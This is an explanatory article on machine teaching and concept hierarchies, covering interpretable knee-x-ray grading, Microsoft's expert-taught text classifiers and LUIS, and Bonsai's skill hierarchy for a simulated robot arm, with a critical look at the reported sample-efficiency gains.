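# Machine teaching with concept hierarchies: building learned systems from concepts that experts specify

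## What machine teaching and concept hierarchies are

Machine teaching is an approach to building artificial intelligence systems in which a subject-matter expert does more than supply correct answers. The expert names the properties, categories or skills that matter to a task, arranges them, and has a learning algorithm build a component for each. A radiologist might name bone spurs and joint width, and a process engineer might name the stages of starting up a furnace. Each named item is a concept, and an arrangement in which higher concepts draw on, choose among or include lower ones is a concept hierarchy. The hope is that the parts of the finished system will correspond to notions people in the field already use, so that those people can check and correct those parts.

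### Learning from examples, from reward, and end to end

For example, radiologists use x-rays to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from grade 0 to grade 4 and is based on bone spurs, narrowing of the space between the bones and other changes in the bone. They often disagree, mostly about neighbouring grades at the mild end.

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives inputs paired with correct answers and adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model's answers come close to the given ones. Here the inputs are x-rays and the answers are grades that radiologists assigned.

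In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from rewards instead of correct answers. An agent (the program that acts) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the algorithm searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that yields the most reward on average. This method has little use in grading a finished x-ray, because the task ends after one answer. It would be more useful if a motorised stand had to turn and tilt until the joint space showed clearly in the image. Nobody could list the right movement for every instant, but it would be easy to reward a readable image.

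End-to-end learning can occur in either setting and concerns how much of a system the algorithm trains at once. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes it as applying gradient-based learning to the system as a whole, which means nudging every parameter in the direction that reduces the final error. An end-to-end knee grader takes in pixels and outputs a grade. It computes many layers of numbers in between, and nobody prescribes what any of them should stand for. One number might come to track bone spurs, and another might track a blend of spurs and image contrast that has no name in medicine.

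Engineers built early computer-aided graders by writing procedures to measure joint-space width, spurs and alignment explicitly, which took considerable labour (Alam, Mahi and colleagues, 2026, *KneeFS-Net*). Networks that learn directly from the x-ray have largely replaced them. DenseNet121, a standard image network that Alam and colleagues trained for comparison, matched the reference grade exactly for 70.8% of 826 knees not used in training. Their own, much smaller network matched it for 70.3% and came within one grade for 97.2%. When they ran the smaller network, without retraining, on 1,000 knees from a Bangladeshi teleradiology service, where image quality varied far more, exact agreement fell to 53.6%. If a radiologist there receives only a grade and it is wrong, they cannot tell whether the error came from how the network assessed the spurs, how it assessed the joint space or how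 it combined the two.

### What the teacher supplies

*Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept as a mapping from any example to a label value, such as from an x-ray to "spur" or "no spur". It defines a teacher as the person who transfers knowledge of concepts to a learning machine. A teacher can label examples, choose informative ones, state how labels relate to one another, or point to useful features of the input. A teacher can also decompose a complex concept by expressing it through simpler ones, which produces a hierarchy.

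Such teachers don't need to know machine learning. Microsoft's *Machine teaching*, written for general readers, mentions lawyers, accountants, nurses and forklift operators, and uses cars to illustrate the benefit of their guidance. An algorithm given a few cars marked good or bad may base its judgments on the fourth number of the licence plate. If a person directs it to fuel economy, safety ratings, crash tests and price, the same few cars can be enough. This is Microsoft's illustration of its own approach, not an experiment, but the reasoning is sound because many irrelevant patterns fit a small set of examples, and a person can rule most of them out.

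In this kind of machine teaching, people name a concept and supply labels for it, and the algorithm learns how to recognise it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from traditional feature engineering, in which people write the function that computes a feature from the raw input.

Researchers also use "machine teaching" for a separate mathematical problem, in which the teacher already knows the exact model wanted and looks for the smallest set of training examples that will lead a given algorithm to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) surveys this work. For instance, a teacher can teach a cut-off point between 0 and 1 with two well-placed examples, one on either side, while a learner that receives random examples needs on the order of 1,000 to come within 0.001 of it.

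### Hierarchies of tasks, of definitions and of kinds

Concept hierarchies look much alike when someone draws them as boxes and lines, but the lines can stand for quite different relations.

In a hierarchy of tasks, a line from one component to another means that the second may act next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* (Gudimella, Story and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that picked up one block and stacked it on another. A component called a selector chose which skill to run, such as orienting the hand, lifting or stacking. The skill ran until it met its stopping condition, and then the selector chose again. The team worked at Bonsai, a company that Microsoft later bought, and called this arrangement a "concept network".

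In a hierarchy of definitions, a line between two concepts means that the lower one is used to calculate the higher one. For example, a system can compute the severity of arthritis from how large the bone spurs are and how narrow the joint gap is. Every lower concept contributes to every answer, so the system doesn't switch between them. Concept bottleneck models have this form. They predict named concepts from an image and then predict the answer from those concepts.

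In a hierarchy of kinds, a line between two concepts means "is a", as in "a sparrow is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". The relation restricts which answers can go together, without requiring any calculation or choice of action. A photograph of a sparrow must also be labeled a bird, but a photograph of a bird may show some other species. In an example from Simard and colleagues, a teacher who states that "Tennis" implies "Sport" settles the sport label for every page about tennis, and can later change all those labels by changing that one relation.

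The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. A selector can choose the wrong skill or have no skill for the situation. In a hierarchy of definitions, a misread joint space carries upward and makes the grade wrong. A classifier that outputs both "sparrow" and "not a bird" has produced a contradiction that anyone can spot without looking at the photograph. Some concept models have almost no hierarchy. According to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), most early ones were built on the unrealistic assumption that concepts are independent, so their concepts form a flat list beneath a single answer.

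### Opaque parts in a readable structure

A network trained to detect bone spurs has millions of parameters, which are no easier to read than those of an end-to-end grader. Simard and colleagues write that in machine teaching each concept "may be a black box, but the concept hierarchy is transparent and interpretable". People can read the named values that pass between components and see how those values combine.

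Suppose that one network scores bone spurs from 0 to 3, another scores joint-space narrowing from 0 to 3, and a simple rule adds the two scores and caps the total at 4. (The real scale does not work by addition.) An x-ray that scores 1 for spurs and 3 for narrowing gets grade 4. A radiologist can see both scores and change the 3 to a 0, which lowers the grade to 1. Replacing a concept's value and recomputing the answer is called an intervention. It supports the kind of explanation that Koh and colleagues describe: if the model had not found the joint space too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis. For a hierarchy of tasks, the equivalent is a log of the selector's choices. Gudimella and colleagues point out that such a log is more informative about a robot's behaviour than a list of joint movements.

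The scores and the rule don't explain how the second network arrived at its 3. It may have measured the gap between the bones, or it may have responded to the look of images from one particular machine, which a specialist clinic uses for its worst cases. The scores and the rule would be the same either way. The teacher could split narrowing into further concepts, such as the gap on the inner and outer sides of the knee, but the networks that score those concepts would still be opaque.

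An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts arthritis partly from swelling. Changing the model's swelling value changes its prediction, though making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis. The method also depends on the x-ray affecting the grade only through the named concepts. If the component that gives the final grade also receives the x-ray itself, it has a side channel, a path from input to answer that bypasses those concepts. When the radiologist sets narrowing to 0, the narrow gap in the x-ray can still affect the grade through that channel.

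### Faithful and post-hoc explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, someone could train an extra network on radiologists' reports to add the sentence "marked narrowing of the joint space" to every high grade. Radiologists would find the sentence convincing, but they couldn't learn from it whether narrowing had affected the grade.

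A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training, when the model has no named concepts built into it. The explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. An imitation can also produce similar outputs from different inputs. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the original model used race.

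*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientific models also simplify, and still give understanding if their users know where the simplification departs from the truth. That seems fair for a researcher looking for hypotheses, but it is less help to a radiologist who has to decide whether to overrule one particular grade. She can't tell from a high average rate of agreement whether the explanation in front of her is a bad one.

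A concept hierarchy could avoid this problem, since the explanation consists of values that the system itself used. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had taken these weights as a built-in explanation of a network's answer, but later work cast doubt on that reading. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reports that later work also cast doubt on many other supposedly interpretable designs. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring faithfulness by degree, because practically every method fails a strict standard.

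*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, as a faithful one should. The test was designed for the explanations that language models give of their own answers, but it could also be applied to the knee model. One group of observers would see the grade for an x-ray, and another would see the grade and the concept scores behind it. Both would then predict the model's grade for a similar knee with a wider gap. If the second group did no better, the scores would explain little. If it did better, the scores might still explain only how the model gets from concepts to a grade, not how it gets from pixels to concepts.

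### What to ask of a concept hierarchy

The choice of concepts limits what the system can express. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that accuracy may fall below that of an unrestricted model if the answer depends strongly on concepts that nobody listed. Experts can also leave out relevant concepts. Alam and colleagues cite a study in which a severity measure that a network derived from knee x-rays explained substantially more of the disparities in pain among underserved patients than Kellgren–Lawrence grades did. Those grades were developed from research on historically narrow populations, and a teacher who faithfully copied the official concepts would carry the same gap into the learned system.

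It also matters whether the components learn separately or together. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained one network to convey a hidden rectangle to another by showing it two points. When both networks learned together, the second recovered the rectangle from points that bore no clear relation to it, in effect a private code. When the second network first learned from random points inside rectangles and then stayed fixed, the first learned to show points near opposite corners, much as a person would. Components of a concept hierarchy pass values to each other in a similar way, so training them together could also let them develop a private code. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), separate training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to give worse answers,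 partly because the final component learns from correct concept values and then has to work with imperfect predictions of them.

A component may not represent the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues check this by measuring concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concept matches the expert's label or, for graded concepts, how closely. Task accuracy, by contrast, measures whether the final answer is right. Low concept accuracy is a clear warning that interventions will mean little. High concept accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that has learned a quirk of the training images will also score well if the test images share that quirk.

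Koh and colleagues recall that end-to-end networks overtook the early concept-based models in accuracy, which left an impression that readable concepts necessarily make a model less accurate. Rudin calls this necessary trade-off a myth, but is most confident about tabular data whose columns already mean something, unlike the pixels of an x-ray. Simard and colleagues exempt problems with abundant labelled data, including computer vision, and recommend machine teaching where labels are scarce and knowledge of the subject is essential. Besides accuracy, the two approaches differ in how much labelling they need and how easily people can correct their errors. A concept-based knee grader needs a radiologist to label spurs and joint spaces as well as grades, which takes many hours of expensive work. In return, a colleague who sees that a "spur" is a flaw in the image can correct that one value and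 get a new grade.

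## Text classifiers taught by subject experts

Microsoft's researchers turned to machine teaching partly because labelling was expensive. In 2017 Simard and colleagues argued that companies wanted far more learned models than the available specialists could build. They put the number of machine learning experts in the tens of thousands, and the number of people who understand some subject well in the tens of millions. Many of the models they had in mind worked with language, such as models to route customer feedback to the right department, help a paralegal sift through hundreds of thousands of briefs, or interpret spoken commands to a television. Microsoft later applied machine teaching to industrial control as well.

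Simard and colleagues describe the usual way of building a text classifier as a loop. The person who needs the classifier writes labelling guidelines and sends perhaps 50,000 examples to outside labellers. When the labels come back, she may find that her guidelines were wrong and have to start again. A machine learning expert then picks an algorithm, engineers adjust the features, and the team tries the model on a fraction of live traffic. One round typically takes weeks. By the time the model breaks, the people who understood it may have left the company. The researchers wanted one person who knows the subject to be able to run the whole process.

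### Teaching as a kind of programming

They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. Everyone said yes to the first question, and answers to the second ranged from "I think so" to "why would it take more than 2 days?" They then asked a handful of machine learning experts whether they could, in a month, teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils as well as they could. One said yes without hesitation, but most were unsure.

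Tetris has too many board positions to check one by one, but Simard and colleagues think the engineers were confident because they know how to split a program into parts, such as scoring and drawing shapes, that are small enough to write and test separately. They expect teachers to gain the same confidence once they can split concepts. The comparison makes teaching look somewhat easier than it is, because Tetris has explicit rules, while nobody has a complete definition of a ladle. Simard and colleagues partly concede this when they write that if teachers knew the program running in their heads, they would hand it over as code and would not need machine learning.

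In this analogy, the learning algorithm is a compiler, the tool that turns an engineer's code into instructions a computer can run. The teacher's labels, features and schemas are the code, so she can save versions of them, undo changes and merge them with a colleague's. They define a feature as a concept that assigns each example a number, such as a count of car brands in a document. A schema is a graph of relationships between concepts, for example that "Tennis" and "Soccer" exclude each other. The output of a simpler concept can also be a feature for a more complex one.

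The teacher searches a large collection of unlabelled documents for one that the model gets wrong, labels it correctly and retrains the model. If the model still gets it wrong, she checks for labelling errors and corrects any she finds. If there are none, the model may lack a feature that separates this document from others, so she adds a feature, builds a new sub-concept or changes the schema. She uses her own knowledge to guide the search. For example, a teacher building a recipe classifier might search for "source of proteins" and discover recipes for insects, which a random sample would probably have missed.

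### Changing one's mind about botanical gardens

Suppose a teacher is building a classifier for web pages about gardening. At first she counts pages about botanical gardens as gardening. Later she decides they belong with tourist attractions. If every page has only the label "gardening" or "not gardening", she has to find all the botanical garden pages and relabel each one.

If she has labelled botanical gardens as a sub-concept from the start, she only has to change its relation to gardening from "included" to "excluded". With 400 such pages, she makes one edit instead of 400, and she can reverse it just as easily. The schema also records her decision for colleagues. Simard and colleagues say that the extra labels in this example help the teacher, not the learning algorithm, because the time she needs to revise her concept does not depend on the number of labels.

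This saves work only if she separated botanical gardens from the rest before she changed her mind. If she now wants to exclude pages that sell garden furniture, and never labelled those separately, she has to search for them. Pages that fit two sub-concepts also need care, because her single edit would exclude a botanical garden's guide to pruning roses along with its opening hours.

### A sub-concept that a simple model needs

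Decomposition saves the teacher work in the gardening example, but it can also let a model learn something it otherwise could not. Simard and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a simple method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A total above zero means "yes" and a total below zero means "no".

Let A be 1 if a customer's message mentions a company's printer and 0 if it does not, and let B do the same for its scanner. The teacher wants messages that mention one product but not both, a pattern that logicians call "exclusive or". With only A and B as features, the score has the form aA + bB + c, and the weights would have to meet four conditions:

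- neither product: c < 0
- printer only: a + c > 0
- scanner only: b + c > 0
- both products: a + b + c < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b + 2c > 0, while adding the first and last gives a + b + 2c < 0. No weights can satisfy both, however many examples the teacher labels.

The difficulty disappears if she adds a third feature, "A and B", which is 1 only when the message mentions both products. One score that then works is A + B − 2(A and B) − 0.5:

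| A | B | A and B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | no |

Logistic regression can also learn the new feature, since A + B − 1.5 is above zero only when A and B are both 1. The teacher has therefore stacked two simple models, each of which computes something she can name.

A small neural network could learn "exclusive or" without anyone supplying a sub-concept. Its intermediate step might compute "A and B", or the pair "A without B" and "B without A", or some blend with no convenient name. The limitation therefore comes from logistic regression, and a teacher with a more flexible model would not need the sub-concept to get the right answers. She might still want it so that she could read and check the intermediate step.

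### What the 2017 proposal leaves untested

Simard and colleagues claim that the hierarchy is readable, but they don't claim this for the black boxes inside it. Someone who opened the gardening project could see which sub-concepts it uses and the labels, features and schema behind each, but not necessarily why the botanical garden classifier returned a positive result for a particular page.

Their paper is a position statement and contains no experiment on this claim. It does not compare a taught hierarchy with a single model on accuracy, the teacher's time or how well people understand the result. Simard and colleagues report that Microsoft products, including the local search service Bing Local, had successfully applied some of their principles, but they give no measurements. They also set aside the difficult problems of finding a model's errors efficiently and judging when the model is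 good enough. Judging when it is good enough is harder than usual here because the teacher picks training examples by searching for interesting cases, so they are not a representative sample of the pages the model will have to classify.

They acknowledge that this approach lowers performance. The teacher never touches the algorithm's settings, and they say an expert who tunes those settings for a particular use will always do better. They compare this to programming, where engineers accept slower software to get a language that is easier to write and maintain. They think teaching is unnecessary in some fields, including computer vision, speech understanding, genomics, click prediction and financial forecasting.

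### How people break down what they know

The approach assumes that experts can break their own concepts into parts. In *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, Ng, Suh and Ramos studied what kinds of knowledge people teach a text classifier, how they think while teaching and where they struggle. In a shorter paper, *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (2020), Ramos, Ng and colleagues, including Suh, report partial results from what appears to be the same study.

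Twenty people each spent 45 minutes teaching a simulated system, played by researchers, to label documents as business, food or both. The participants used paper documents, highlighters and sticky notes. They labelled documents, wrote down any knowledge they thought useful and arranged it all in a map at the end. When the "system" did not understand a notion, the participant had to explain it, for instance by defining "header" in terms of font size and the order of the content.

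The researchers told participants not to worry about how the system worked, but they formed theories about it anyway. Many wrote rules, such as one that labelled a document as food if certain keywords appeared more than five times. Some wanted to mark evidence as strong or weak. Many looked for knowledge specific to one label, even though a document could carry both, and some dismissed "money" as too general to be useful.

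That last habit could produce a poor hierarchy. A restaurant chain's annual report is about business and food, and "money" may help to identify it even though the word also appears in recipes for cheap meals. A learning algorithm can give such a feature a modest weight, but only if the teacher supplies it. Ramos and colleagues point out that a tool's design also affects what people teach. The teaching tool MATE does not let teachers state rules, which may make it easier to learn but limits what they can express.

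In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues found a similar mixture of skill and guesswork with images. Twelve people explained a visual concept, such as a bird's nest in use, to a researcher playing the part of a learner. They began with the typical case and added exceptions after seeing counterexamples. One participant had to revise his explanation after seeing a very unusual-looking nest. Eight of the twelve said they had adjusted their explanations to what they thought the learner could understand.

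People can evidently break concepts down, though their first attempt is likely to be incomplete, and questions from the learner help them improve it. But the learner in both role-play studies was a person who already knew what a header or a nest was, so neither study shows that a model trained on the same explanations would have been accurate. Sultanum and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet validated teaching beyond labels in more concrete scenarios.

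### Measured effects on time and error

Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022) trained a text classifier in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*. It sorts students' questions for Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant at Georgia Tech, into 26 types. The teacher labels the question "How do I turn in an assignment?" as "submission", marks "turn" and "in" as important, and marks three other words as irrelevant. She then approves replacements for the important words, such as "submit" for "turn". The system uses the approved words to write new training sentences and replaces the irrelevant words with suggestions from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. One teacher's feedback produced an average of 16 variations per question.

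Taneja and colleagues compared machine teaching with ordinary labelling, in which questions arrive in random order, and with active learning, in which the algorithm first presents the questions it is least certain about. Machine teaching had an error rate 14.9% lower than ordinary labelling and 4.2% lower than active learning, in relative terms. The two teachers worked through 205 and 216 questions. Each question took one of them about eight times as long as ordinary labelling and the other about four times as long. For the same time spent, ordinary labelling reduced error more at the start, but machine teaching achieved the largest reduction overall.

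The 4.2% relative improvement over active learning is small in absolute terms. When the researchers replaced the teacher's variations with the same number of automatic ones, made by randomly inserting, swapping and deleting words and by substituting synonyms, the error rate rose by 3.15 percentage points, or 11%. Those two figures imply an error rate of roughly 29% with the teacher's variations, so the improvement over active learning is a little over one percentage point, or about four of the 317 real questions in the test set.

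There is better evidence that the teacher's judgment mattered. One teacher spent 72% of the teaching time approving replacement words, and when the system chose replacements for important words without approval, the error rate rose slightly. The taught model's error rate was also 0.94 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on the full set of 28,100 labelled questions. However, the researchers had generated that set by filling names into 766 templates, so it had less variety than its size suggests and lacked the new phrasings that a teacher can add. The taught model had also started with about 5,600 of the same questions.

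The two teachers were the paper's first two authors, who knew the system and how they would measure success, and they warn that this may have favoured their method. They gave feedback on individual words and did not build a concept hierarchy. The experiment supports the idea that a teacher can usefully supply more than labels, but it doesn't test whether arranging concepts in a hierarchy helps.

### From LUIS to language models

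The best-known product of this research was LUIS, a Microsoft service for building software that interprets users' requests. Microsoft Research's *Machine Teaching Group* page presented it alongside PICL, a platform for interactive concept learning, as a tool for people without data science knowledge. According to the page, teachers would also be able to reuse each other's concepts. For example, models that recognise part numbers and prices could feed a model that extracts lists of materials, and might also help another identify sales receipts.

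Microsoft stopped customers from creating new LUIS resources in October 2022. In *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality*, a post on a company blog, PeytonFraser (2025) announced that the website would close in October 2025 and the service on 31 March 2026. Microsoft has since confirmed that all requests to LUIS now fail. Its successor, conversational language understanding, still lets customers train a model on their own examples. But according to Microsoft's release notes, previews in July and August 2025 let customers define types of request with a large language model and recognise them without further training. Trained classifiers remain in use, and Microsoft lists an expiry date of March 2029 for current deployments of its custom text classification.

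This changes how the 2017 exemptions should be interpreted. At that time, a small firm sorting its own documents with few labels was a natural case for machine teaching. A language model already trained on vast amounts of text can now often classify those documents from a written description, so saving labels is a weaker reason to build a hierarchy. The expected sacrifice in performance is also less certain. A specialist's tuned classifier may still outperform a language model using a description on a given task, but testing this requires enough labeled documents.

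The expert's knowledge is still necessary, but she can now express some of it in a sentence. "Pages about growing plants, excluding botanical gardens" is a small decomposition, and she can remove the exclusion by deleting the last three words. But the language model has to interpret the exclusion again for each page. It may exclude a page listing a garden's opening hours but not one about the garden's history, and the expert can't tell why from the final label alone.

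She could instead ask the language model two questions, whether a page is about gardening and whether it is about a botanical garden, and combine the answers with a fixed rule. A language model could even suggest the sub-concepts, as language models have done for image classifiers. She could then read and correct the intermediate answers in the resulting hierarchy. Each answer would still come from a black box, so she would need some labelled pages to check that the model applied the term "botanical garden" as she would.

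## A robot arm trained from separate skills

Unlike a text classifier, which gives one answer per document, a robot arm has to choose a movement many times a second, and each movement changes what it can do next. An expert who divides such a task into parts must therefore also decide when one part ends and the next begins. In 2017 the start-up Bonsai tried this approach on a simulated arm that grasped a block and stacked it on a cube. Gudimella and colleagues reported that their hierarchy of skills needed 45 times fewer training samples than the best previous method. The arm worked very well, but the 45-fold figure is misleading.

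The arm was a Kinova JACO with six joints and three fingers, simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The team chose a rectangular prism as the block because this gripper could handle it easily. The simulator supplied the exact positions of the block and the cube, so the system never had to find them in a camera image.

### The parts of a concept network

A concept network has three types of concept. A control concept produces actions, such as target speeds for the joints. It can be a policy learned by reinforcement learning or a conventional controller written by an engineer. A selector chooses among the concepts below it, which can include other selectors, so a group of skills can serve as one larger skill. A transformation changes the information going into or out of a concept. It might turn a camera image into the name of an object, or remove the cube's position from the input of a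 skill that only handles the block.

Each control concept also has a validity region, the set of states in which it may run. It must stop if the arm leaves this region. Learned policies need this limit because training shapes their behaviour only in the states they encounter. In an unfamiliar state, the policy still outputs joint speeds, but they may not make sense. When one of Bonsai's selectors chose a concept in a state outside the concept's region, the concept did nothing, and the selector gradually learned to avoid that choice.

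Validity regions also shorten training by ending hopeless attempts early. Engineers can set narrower regions for a deployed machine than for training, which leaves a margin for error. Gudimella and colleagues say this makes deployment safer. That is plausible, but they report no trials in which something pushed the arm out of a region. Stopping a skill is also safe only if the arm can stop safely where it is.

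### One episode, from reaching to stacking

The team first planned four skills: reaching the block, grasping it, moving it to the cube and stacking it. Their learning algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), improves a policy in small steps. TRPO had difficulty learning a single policy for grasping the block, so the team split grasping into orienting the hand and lifting the block, and added a second selector to choose between them.

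An episode lasts at most 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds at 20 steps a second. The block and the cube start up to 10 cm from their usual positions along each axis, and turned by up to about 57 degrees. A successful episode goes as follows:

1. Reach. The top selector receives the positions of the block, the cube and the point where the fingertips would meet. It chooses a moving skill, which brings the hand to the block.
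2. Orient. The top selector chooses grasping, and the grasping selector chooses orienting. This skill moves the six arm joints while a fixed command holds the fingers open. It succeeds when the fingers line up with the block and the point between them is 1.5 cm above it. It stops early if the hand strays too far or tips the block by more than 15 degrees.
3. Lift. The grasping selector chooses lifting, which closes two opposed fingers on the block and raises it. The skill succeeds at a set height and stops early if the block leaves an imaginary cylinder around its starting point.
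4. Move. The top selector takes over again and chooses a second moving skill, which carries the block to the cube.
5. Stack. The last skill moves the six arm joints while the fingers grip with moderate force. It succeeds when the block lines up with the cube and touches it. It stops early if the block touches the ground or gets too far from the cube.

The two moving skills used inverse kinematics, a standard way to calculate the joint angles that put a hand in a given place. The team trained the other three skills with TRPO, froze them, and then trained the selectors with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm suited to picking from a short list.

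Each learned skill had its own reward. For orienting, one part of the reward was 1 − x^0.4, where x is the average misalignment of the fingers on a scale from 0 to 1. A hand with x = 0.5 earns about 0.24, one with x = 0.1 earns about 0.60, and a perfectly aligned hand earns 1, so the last small correction adds a large share of the reward. The reward also shrank as time passed. The top selector's reward was a fixed amount for each stage the arm had reached.

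The split between orienting and lifting may have more to do with the algorithm than with the task. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes how a DeepMind team had, earlier that year, trained a simulated JACO arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The team used a different algorithm, and the arm learned grasping as one skill, which succeeded in 99.2% of 1,000 trials. Bonsai's extra concept is like the "A and B" feature that logistic regression needed in the printer and scanner example, in that a different learner could have done without it. Bonsai's "Lift" skill closes the fingers on the block, which most people would call grasping.

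### The options framework

Bonsai adapted its method from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who extended reinforcement learning from single actions to courses of action that last for some time. They called such a course of action an option, and defined it by three components:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option can start
- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs
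- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door. Its policy would be to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination condition would be that the door is open. A single action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way.

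To choose well, the agent estimates Q(s, o), the total reward it can expect if it starts option o in state s and makes the best choices it can afterwards. Suppose the option ends k steps later in state s′, having collected reward r on the way. The agent then updates its estimate:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γ^k max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and an option takes 10 steps, earns no reward and ends where the best next option is worth 1, the estimate moves towards 0.9^10, or about 0.35. All 10 steps count as one decision. Bonsai's top selector could likewise complete an episode with four good choices, while a policy that controlled the joints directly would need up to 150 good commands.

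Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They compared planning with single-cell moves and planning with eight ready-made options, each of which led from a room to one of its exits. Accurate estimates spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of calculation with single moves, but by a whole room with the options. After two rounds with the options, the planner had a route to the goal from every cell.

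The goal in that test was a hallway. When the researchers moved it to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the planning problem, because none of them ended there. Adding back the single-cell moves fixed this. A set of skills can therefore make planning much faster and still lack something the task needs.

Gudimella and colleagues overstate the difference between their concepts and options when they say that a concept, unlike an option, can be a network of smaller concepts. Sutton and colleagues already allowed options that select other options, and much of their paper is about looking inside options to improve them. They also showed how an agent can interrupt an option when switching to another looks more valuable than continuing. Bonsai's selectors treat each skill as a black box and wait for it to stop, which is the practice that Sutton and colleagues wanted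 to improve on.

Validity regions are also close to the 1999 framework, since they combine an initiation set with a rule to stop outside it. Bonsai's additions were mostly engineering. Each concept in its networks can have its own inputs, outputs, reward and training algorithm, and transformations fit the concepts together. A company could have one group work on grasping and another on movement, and replace either component later.

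### Forty-five times fewer samples

A sample in these experiments is one step of simulated experience. Gudimella and colleagues give these training costs:

| Component | How the team built it | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two moving skills | Inverse kinematics | None |
| Orient | TRPO | About 2–3 million |
| Lift | TRPO | No typical figure; one run failed within 7.5 million |
| Stack | TRPO | About 2–3 million |
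| Grasping selector | DQN | No separate figure |
| Top selector | DQN | 22,000 |

They left the failed lifting run out of their plotted results and attributed the failure to a strict limit on how far the block could move sideways. The finished network completed all 500 test episodes, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. DeepMind's arm stacked its bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, but the two teams used different objects, so the training method may not explain the gap.

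The figure of 45 is DeepMind's one million samples divided by the 22,000 for Bonsai's top selector. But the selector learned only the order in which to use existing skills. In Popov and colleagues' million-sample run, the algorithm learned a single policy for all nine joints and the whole task.

That run also relied on earlier training. Each attempt began at a random point along the path of a controller that the team had already trained, so the arm often started with much of the work done. The million samples don't include the training of that controller, just as the 22,000 don't include the training of the skills. Gudimella and colleagues mention DeepMind's earlier training, but the comparison is still unfair because the two systems had such different amounts left to learn.

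Comparing all the samples each team needed is more informative. Popov and colleagues also trained their arm from scratch, in under 10 million samples. Bonsai's orienting and stacking skills together took 4 to 6 million samples, not counting lifting. Even if lifting had taken no samples, Bonsai would have reduced the total by a factor of about 2.5 at most. If lifting took more than 4 to 6 million samples, Bonsai did not reduce the total. Bonsai also had two ready-made moving skills and fixed commands for some of the fingers, which reduced what its algorithms had to learn.

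DeepMind's single policy also depended on people dividing the task into stages. When the arm received a reward only for a finished stack, and always started with both bricks on the table, it never learned the task. It succeeded from scratch after the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick, and rewards that rose as the hand or the brick got closer to its target. The researchers put their knowledge of the stages into the reward, while Bonsai put it into both the reward and the structure of the system.

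Mark Hammond, Bonsai's founder, told Microsoft that reinforcement learning without such guidance often never finds a solution. DeepMind's failed runs support that claim, but they don't show that the guidance has to come as separate components.

Another advantage of separate components is that people can reuse them. At 20 steps a second, 22,000 samples take about 18 minutes of simulated arm time, and a million take almost 14 hours. If a factory already had the skills, it could train a selector for a new task with very little data. This is probably the best argument for concept networks, but the 2017 experiment includes only one task. A skill that works on this block may fail on a bottle, and engineers would lose this advantage if they had to retrain it.

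### What a log of skills can explain

Gudimella and colleagues recommend the log of the selectors' choices as an explanation, but they did not test whether it helps anyone predict the robot's behaviour, find a fault or repair one. All 500 of their episodes succeeded, so they had no failures to diagnose.

The log for this task is useful mainly when something goes wrong, since it lists the same five skills in the same order whenever everything goes well. If it showed "Orient" several times in a row, an engineer would know that the arm was having trouble lining up with the block and could look at that skill first. The log is a faithful record of the selector's choices, in the sense introduced earlier, because choosing "Orient" runs that skill's network and no other. But it doesn't show why the selector made those choices or why the hand kept missing.

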